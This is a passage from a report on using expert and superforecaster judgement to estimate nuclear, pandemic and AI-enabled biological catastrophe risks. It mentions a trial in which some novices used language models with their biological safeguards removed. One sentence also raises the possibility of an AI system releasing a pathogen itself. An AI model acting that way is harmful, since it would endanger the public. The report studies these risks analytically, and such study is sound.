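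| 2022 tournament | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2050 | 3.4% (13) | 1.83% (88) |
| 2022 tournament | The same | By 2100 | 8% (13) | 4% (88) |
| 2022 tournament | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | By 2100 | 0.55% (13) | 0.074% (88) |

For forecasts to 2100, the experts' median probability of catastrophe is about 15 times their median for extinction, and the superforecasters' is 54 times theirs. The two groups differ from each other much less. The experts' median is twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about seven times theirs for extinction. Estimates in this table that a newspaper could report as "the risk of nuclear war" range from 0.07% to nearly 30%.

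The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that experts and superforecasters disagreed more about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, than about the chance of war. Their median forecasts fit this, since dividing the probability of extinction by that of catastrophe implies that the experts saw about a 7% chance that a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone, compared with about 2% for the superforecasters. Some teams doubted the climate models because many of the researchers behind them had campaigned for arms control, though one team noted that frightening results could also have led the researchers to campaign.

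One comparison in the table suggests that small differences between forecasts are unreliable. Superforecasters in the 2024 study gave a 1% chance to a disaster that kills 10 million people, but two years earlier superforecasters gave 1.83% to one that kills a tenth of humanity. The smaller disaster should be more likely over the same period, since any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 10 million people. The 2024 study's shorter horizon explains only part of the gap, because 1.83% by 2050 is roughly 1.4% over that study's 21 years. The panels were different and the news had changed, but a factor of two between superforecaster medians is probably within the noise.

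The Lugar question is one of the few here with a known answer, since no such attack happened by 2015. That outcome favors a forecast of 5% over one of 50% by a factor of only 1.9, so it is weak evidence about which of the 79 respondents to trust.

### Where judgement enters a fault tree

A fault tree begins with the disaster and works backwards through the events that could cause it. Analysts multiply the probabilities of events that must all happen, and can roughly add small probabilities when any one event is enough. In 2013, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler published a fault tree for inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In such a war, one side launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett extended the tree in 2018 to all the important scenarios between all relevant states, but they did not calculate an overall probability.

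A much simpler version of the first tree, with invented numbers, shows where the experts come in. It needs four inputs for each country.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Serious false alarms per year | 0.1 | Records, some of them secret |
| Share of the time spent in a crisis | 5% | Records, once someone has defined a crisis |
| Chance that an alarm leads to a launch during a crisis | 5% | Expert judgement |
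| Chance that an alarm leads to a launch in calm times | 0.05% | Expert judgement |

The crisis branch gives 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.025% a year. The calm branch gives 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.0005, or about 0.005%. They add up to 0.03% a year for one country and 0.06% for two, or 1.2% over 20 years.

If another expert put the chance of a launch during a crisis at 0.5% and a third put it at 50%, the 20-year risk would be 0.3% or 9.7%, respectively. We can hardly tell from history which is right, because at the assumed rates of alarms and crises, the two countries together would have had about 16 serious alarms in 80 years, with less than one expected during a crisis. The tree's answer therefore depends mostly on one opinion, even though the tree looks more objective than a survey.

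Experts also choose the tree's structure. This one assumes that alarms are equally common in crises and in calm times. If forces on high alert produce three times as many alarms, the central estimate rises from 1.2% to 3.1%. Beard and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks partly because they better handle connections like the one between crises and alarms.

Forecasters who leave out a path to war will underestimate the risk, but splitting the risk into more branches can itself raise their estimate. The National Academies cite an experiment in which people estimated the chance that a death was due to unnatural causes. Their average answer was about 70% higher when they estimated accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately and added them up.

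Booker calls it a "self-elicitation" when one author draws the tree and fills in all the numbers. Her examples include Martin Hellman's 2008 model, which multiplies the probabilities of a chain of events leading from a crisis to war. Hellman put the annual chance of a Cuba-like crisis in which someone uses a nuclear weapon at between 0.2% and 1%, or 4% to 18% over 20 years. Beard and colleagues add that he openly chose his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist. Such authors at least write down their reasons, so a reader who rejects one step can replace that number and recalculate.

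### Whether deterrence arguments can become probabilities

A tree of this kind suggests how to express an argument about deterrence as a number. Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious would lower the estimated chance of a launch during a crisis. Sagan's claim that organisations fail would raise the estimated number of false alarms, or the estimated chance that officers pass one on to a leader. People disagree about whether experts can put sensible figures on such effects.

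Booker advises against asking experts for probabilities unless they already think in them. Some of their uncertainty, such as about what a leader's threat means, does not concern whether a definite event will happen. Experts also break the rules of probability, for example by giving an event a 5% chance of happening and later a 90% chance of not happening. And people are bad at judging rare events, because one in a million feels much like one in ten million. She would ask for odds, rankings or verbal likelihoods instead. She also opposes testing experts on questions with known answers, because learning to give accurate probabilities takes prompt, frequent and relevant feedback. Nuclear experts don't get that kind of feedback, unlike weather forecasters.

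On the other side, Beard and colleagues argue that governments have to choose between risks, which requires quantities. The National Academies point out that people attach a wide range of probabilities to a word like "unlikely", and that explicit probabilities would at least let someone check forecasters' accuracy in the long run. They favour combining careful interviews with tests of accuracy, partly because superforecasters have often beaten intelligence analysts who had classified information. But they concede that there may be too few nuclear events for this to work, and that modest training does not cure overconfidence. In one study, ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time missed it 41% of the time before participants received feedback and 23% of the time afterwards.

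Booker's alternatives, odds and rankings, don't solve the problem. Odds of 19 to 1 against are the same as a 5% probability, and a government can't decide from a ranking whether the top risk justifies spending a billion dollars. Interviewers can catch inconsistent answers by asking the question both ways. Her point about rare events is much harder to answer. It is a strong objection to the extinction figures, which are best read as orders of magnitude, but a weaker one to a forecast of 1% or 5%, as long as the question defines the event.

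### What the National Academies recommend

The National Academies conclude that information elicited from experts is often all that is available on some parts of nuclear risk, and that decision-makers need to know its sources and possible biases. They doubt that a single figure for the overall risk is much use for policy, because it is so uncertain and because leaders differ in how much risk they will accept. They see a risk estimate as only one input to a decision, since law, budgets and politics matter too.

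They think comparisons between options are often more useful than absolute risks, and the invented fault tree partly supports this. If a better hotline halved the chance of a launch during a crisis, it would cut the total risk by 42% with the central estimate, 17% with the low one and 49% with the high one. These reductions differ by a factor of about three, while the absolute risks differ by a factor of more than 30.

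The 2024 forecasts show that knowing a policy's relative effect on risk may not be enough to judge whether it is worthwhile. Respondents considered "failsafe reviews", in which nuclear-armed states look for and correct weaknesses that could lead to an accidental launch. According to the online summary of *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, experts thought the reviews would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and superforecasters thought 10%. These cuts would lower the experts' median risk estimate from 5% to 4% and the superforecasters' from 1% to 0.9%. With at least 10 million deaths at stake, the reviews would prevent at least 100,000 expected deaths by the experts' estimates and at least 10,000 by the superforecasters'. Either figure would justify a cheap review, but for an expensive policy with the same relative effect, the choice could depend on the absolute risk.

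## How reviews of pandemic risk use expert opinion

Pandemic forecasters have more data than nuclear forecasters, but nearly all of it concerns natural outbreaks. Laboratory accidents have caused a few small outbreaks and perhaps one pandemic, and no biological attack has come close to killing 1% of humanity. Analysts can therefore estimate natural risk by starting from a historical rate, but they have to rely mostly on judgement for accidents and attacks.

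Bridget Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that most teams in the 2022 tournament put the historical chance of a natural pathogen killing over 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The teams then debated adjustments for vaccines and disease surveillance, which lower the risk, and for travel and changing land use, which raise it. Most forecasters settled on a risk below the historical rate. For most questions about biological weapons, the teams' historical rate was zero, and they disagreed about whether to count failed attempts and suspected attacks.

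Natural outbreaks also let researchers check experts' judgement within months. In mid-March 2020, when COVID-19 had killed fewer than 100 people in the United States, a panel of experts estimated a 66% chance of more than 100,000 US deaths by the end of the year and a 46% chance of more than 250,000. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* compares this with a computer model the federal government used later that month, which predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The actual number by the end of the year was about 350,000.

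Experts don't always forecast epidemics well. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* cites two studies of COVID-19 in Europe in which people predicted cases better than models did, but deaths less well. It also cites a British study in which experts and laypeople both underestimated the epidemic, though the experts were more accurate. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* reports that practised amateurs on Metaculus seem to have beaten infectious disease modellers on several questions. Nobody can run such comparisons for engineered pandemics, which account for most of the extinction risk that experts attribute to pandemics. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a survey at a 2008 conference in which the estimated risk of extinction by 2100 was 0.05% from natural pandemics and 2% from engineered ones.

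### The origin of COVID-19

The historical rate of laboratory accidents depends partly on whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. The tournament's organisers had a rule that uncertain cases like this one would count in proportion to the probability a panel of experts gave them. For example, an outbreak with a 30% chance of having escaped from a laboratory would count as 0.3 of an escape.

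Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024), in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, asked experts for that kind of probability in a survey for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank. Of the 1,138 people they invited, 168 from 47 countries gave usable answers: 78 epidemiologists, 74 virologists and 16 specialists in biosafety, biosecurity or evolutionary genetics. On average, respondents put the chance of a natural origin at 77% and of a research-related accident at 21%, so COVID-19 would count as about a fifth of a laboratory escape under the tournament's rule.

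The median probability for a natural origin was 90%, well above the mean, because a minority strongly disagreed. Forty-two experts were at least 96% sure of a natural origin, while five gave it 10% or less. About one in five gave some other origin at least a 50% chance. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a web summary of the survey, says this fifth thought an accident more likely. That is a slight overstatement, because the group includes anyone who answered exactly 50%.

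Superforecasters gave nearly the same answer. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Covid Origins* (2024), more than 50 of them discussed the question openly, wrote over 750 comments and gave a 74% probability to a natural origin and 1% to causes such as deliberate release, which leaves about 25% for an accident. Superforecasters and experts usually differ much more on extinction. Their agreement here is only modest evidence that both are right, because superforecasters who research a scientific question mostly read what scientists have written.

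The survey excluded scientists in countries that Freedom House, a US organisation, rates as "not free", including China and Russia. Ackerman and colleagues used this rule, and kept answers anonymous, to protect respondents from pressure and retaliation. That is a good reason, but the rule excluded the scientists closest to the first cases.

Critics were more interested in what respondents had read. Ackerman and colleagues asked respondents which studies and documents on a list they knew, including one study that didn't exist. According to the South African news site Medical Brief, 33% claimed to know the invented study. But 78% did not know DEFUSE, a 2018 grant proposal for research on bat coronaviruses that many supporters of the laboratory theory consider crucial. Some critics concluded that the experts' opinions were worthless.

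That goes too far, because not having read a document matters only if reading it would change the forecast. Ackerman and colleagues found no significant difference between experts who said they knew at least four of the studies and those who knew fewer. But if a third of respondents will claim to know a study that doesn't exist, the "familiar" group probably includes many people who don't know the evidence, which could easily hide a real difference. A better test would be to give a random half of the experts a summary of DEFUSE, along with the best reply from those who think it unimportant, and compare their answers with the other half's.

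Only 12% of the experts surveyed thought no more research into the origin of COVID-19 was needed, while 51% saw major gaps. Nine in ten expected the next pandemic to be natural. The survey also included a question on whether learning the origin of COVID-19 would change their view of the next pandemic.

| If research proves that COVID-19 was | Next pandemic from an accident: more likely | No change | Less likely |
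|---|---|---|---|
| A research-related accident | 42% | 47% | 11% |
| Natural | 10% | 58% | 32% |

More respondents would raise their estimate of laboratory risk if COVID-19 were proved to have come from an accident than would lower it if a natural origin were proved. Some of them may be inconsistent, but the two changes should also differ in size when an expert already thinks one origin is more likely. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that COVID-19 was natural and puts the chance that the next pandemic will come from a laboratory accident at 10%. If proof of an accident would raise that estimate to 28%, proof of a natural origin should lower it only to 8%, and she may reasonably report so small a drop as no change. The survey didn't ask how much estimates would change, so the origin of COVID-19 could be a major or a minor crux for forecasts of laboratory risk.

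If an accident were proven, 74% of the experts would change their views on how to prevent the first human infection, compared with 46% if a natural origin were proven. The 11% who would then think another accident less likely probably expect governments to tighten the rules.

### Laboratory accidents

The dispute about accidents began well before COVID-19. In 2012, two groups reported adapting bird flu to spread between mammals, and some scientists called for a halt to this kind of research, often called gain-of-function research. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) opposed creating new pathogens that could cause a pandemic but supported nearly all other work on dangerous pathogens. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu projects, replied in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* (2015).

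*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes the researcher Daniel Rozell's comparison of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate with Fouchier's. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance each year of starting a pandemic, or once in 1,000 to 10,000 years of work. Fouchier estimated once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

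Both sides started from the same US reports of thefts, losses and releases of dangerous agents between 2004 and 2010. Such estimates multiply the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads widely. For example, a 0.2% chance of infection per laboratory-year and a 5% to 50% chance of spread would produce Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Their range describes a typical laboratory, whereas Fouchier estimated the risk from his own. His staff worked in pairs, handled the virus only inside sealed cabinets, wore protective equipment, and were vaccinated against the strain, so he lowered his estimate.

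The sides also drew different conclusions from the fact that US laboratories reported no accidental infections with viruses in those seven years. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) responded with the rule of three, which some nuclear forecasters also used. With 2,000 laboratory-years and no cases, for instance, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% a year. They added that workers had caught infections in high-security laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom, and that most countries underreport such cases.

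Fouchier reasonably argued that a careful laboratory should not be assigned the accident rate of an average one, but his number is very hard to believe because precautions can fail together. Suppose a laboratory has seven safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, and an escape requires all seven to fail. If they fail independently, the chance of an escape is one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the laboratory is so badly run that each safeguard fails half the time. The overall chance of an escape rises to about one in 13,000, nearly 800 times higher. To defend a figure like one in 33 billion, Fouchier would have to be almost certain that nothing of this kind could happen.

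Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too. They put deaths in such a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion, and Rozell quotes an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year. But the low death toll multiplied by the low probability, 0.01%, is 200, a tenth of the lower figure Rozell quotes. That figure seems to combine the low death toll with the high probability.

The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014, and the National Institutes of Health hired the firm Gryphon Scientific to assess its risks and benefits independently. The firm produced a new estimate for all US research of this type instead of adopting either side's number. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* then extended that estimate to the whole world.

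| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of a pandemic each year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Accidents at one laboratory | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Fouchier | Accidents in his own research | One in 33 billion |
| Gryphon Scientific | Accidents in all US research of this type | 0.002% to 0.1% |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Accidents and misuse worldwide | 0.016% to 0.8% |

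The last row shows Gryphon's figures multiplied by eight. They are doubled because the firm judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious as accidents, then multiplied by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This gives a risk of between 0.3% and 15% over 20 years.

Gryphon's range is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's than to Fouchier's, although it covers several laboratories and so implies a lower risk for each. Its upper end is 50 times its lower end, so the assessment left more uncertainty than Lipsitch and Inglesby reported. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked on the assessment, call for basic research on how accidents happen. Such research would probably narrow the range more than asking more experts would.

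The number of laboratories matters as much as the risk at each one. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were working on modified bird flu in 2017. If that number stayed the same for 20 years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would imply a 3% to 24% chance of a pandemic, while Fouchier's would imply less than one in 100 million. Averaging those results would give a regulator an answer that depended almost entirely on Lipsitch and Inglesby's inputs. It would be more useful to have an inspector find out which of the 14 laboratories meet Fouchier's standards, so that the regulator could apply the appropriate estimate to each. In 2023, the editorial *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* said the controversy "was never resolved".

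### Deliberate attacks

Attacks are harder to forecast because they depend on what people want as well as what they can do. In 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that they were more likely to obtain a biological weapon than a nuclear one. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* notes that the commission's report arguably didn't support the prediction. No mass-casualty biological attack happened by the end of 2013. Without reasons to examine, readers couldn't tell whether the commission had overestimated terrorists' skill, their interest in such weapons or something else.

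In the tournament, many forecasters doubted that anyone would want a biological weapon when bombs are cheaper and easier to aim. Others replied that states without nuclear weapons might want one as a deterrent, and that a group hoping to kill everyone wouldn't care about aim. Forecasters also disagreed about how hard it would be to make a pathogen that was both deadly and contagious.

In a Delphi study of bioweapons risk that Boddie and co-authors published in 2015, experts still disagreed widely after the structured rounds. A Delphi panel can correct a misread question or supply a missing fact, but possibly no one on the panel knows the facts that would settle a disagreement about terrorists' intentions. Any panellists who base their answers on classified intelligence also can't include it in their written reasons.

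A more recent Delphi study, in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, asked experts to rank hypothetical threats by level of concern. They tended to rank natural outbreaks first, followed by accidental and then deliberate releases of natural pathogens. This ranking can be consistent with the 2008 conference survey, in which engineered pandemics accounted for nearly all of the extinction risk, because someone can worry most about natural outbreaks because they are frequent and still think that only an engineered pathogen could kill everyone.

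### AI and biological risk

AI might change the risk of an attack or an accident by giving more people the skills to make a pathogen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. They estimated this probability as things stood, then again assuming language models gained each of several abilities. These are the experts' medians.

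| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and checks on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts', which is unusual for a dispute about AI. A smaller review in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also found similar medians among six experts and five superforecasters, with great uncertainty in both groups. The experts expected the safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk, so their forecasts support adopting the safeguards even if one distrusts the exact probabilities.

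Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level in April 2025. Someone who accepted the experts' conditional forecast would now put the risk at 1.5%.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after the o3 result. Their median forecast for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. These were different panels, and some respondents may not have known about the test. The first panel may also have imagined that an AI able to pass it would be much more capable in other ways.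 Still, the comparison is a reason for caution about conditional forecasts, because people may change their estimates much less when an event happens than they say they will. Asking the original 46 experts again would show whether they have changed their estimates.

The second survey centred on a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before seeing the results, the forecasters predicted how many people in each group would finish all three tasks.

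| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to five people out of 76 and four out of 77. These counts are far too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but they are enough to reject the large benefit that most forecasters expected, since a success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 people.

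The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have done a task for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The experts had also expected AI to succeed on the written test later than it did, yet they overestimated how much it would help a novice. Both mistakes are compatible with AI that is good at answering questions about experiments but much worse at helping a beginner carry one out.

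After learning the result, 65 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates became much less spread out. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the result and to seeing one another's forecasts, but they showed forecasters both at once, so conformity could account for some of it.

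The forecasters said a bigger effect in a future trial would raise their estimates of the risk. The median would rise to 0.7% if a quarter of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. They expected only 7% to succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have often underestimated AI, and models have improved since mid-2025, so the trial is a poor guide to how much newer models would help a novice. Repeating it would be a good way to find out.

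### Questions kept out of the discussion

All the methods for weighing arguments assume that people can state the arguments. In biology, a good argument that a catastrophe is possible may include a description of how to cause one. Researchers call such a description an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm.

For this reason, the organisers of the 2022 tournament left the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main rounds. They asked for those probabilities, without written reasons, in surveys before and after the tournament. The main rounds did include questions about less extreme events, such as whether a laboratory escape or an attack would kill a certain number of people.

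The groups nearly agreed on the probability of catastrophe from natural pathogens, with medians of 1% among superforecasters and 0.85% among biological risk experts. The experts' median for extinction from any pathogen, natural or engineered, was more than 80 times the superforecasters'. Yet the groups gave fairly similar answers to the less extreme questions they had discussed. Williams suggests that one or both groups failed to connect their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to disaster. Alternatively, the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen itself.

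Without written reasons, a reader can't tell whether the experts knew of a danger that superforecasters had missed or had simply given a high number to a frightening possibility. Written reasons would probably have shown which explanation was right. Discussion might not have closed the gap between the two groups' forecasts, since months of it did little to narrow the gap on AI.

The expert figure also rests on few answers. Fourteen biological risk experts answered the first survey but only seven answered the last, so their final median is the fourth-highest of seven answers. Williams adds that the organisers recruited some of them through groups concerned with existential risk, whose members are probably more worried than most people in biosecurity. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* nevertheless treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for biological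 catastrophe, partly because participants had debated the questions and encountered relevant expertise, although they never debated the most extreme biological risks.

A small vetted group could discuss the arguments in private and publish its probabilities with a general summary. Its members might correct one another's mistakes, but outsiders would have to trust that their arguments were good. The 2025 study of AI partly avoided the problem by asking how test results and safeguards would change the risk, which people can discuss without describing an attack. Williams also suggests short-range questions, such as how many new animal-to-human infections health agencies will detect, or what share of companies that make synthetic DNA will screen their customers. Forecasters could debate these questions openly and be scored on their answers.
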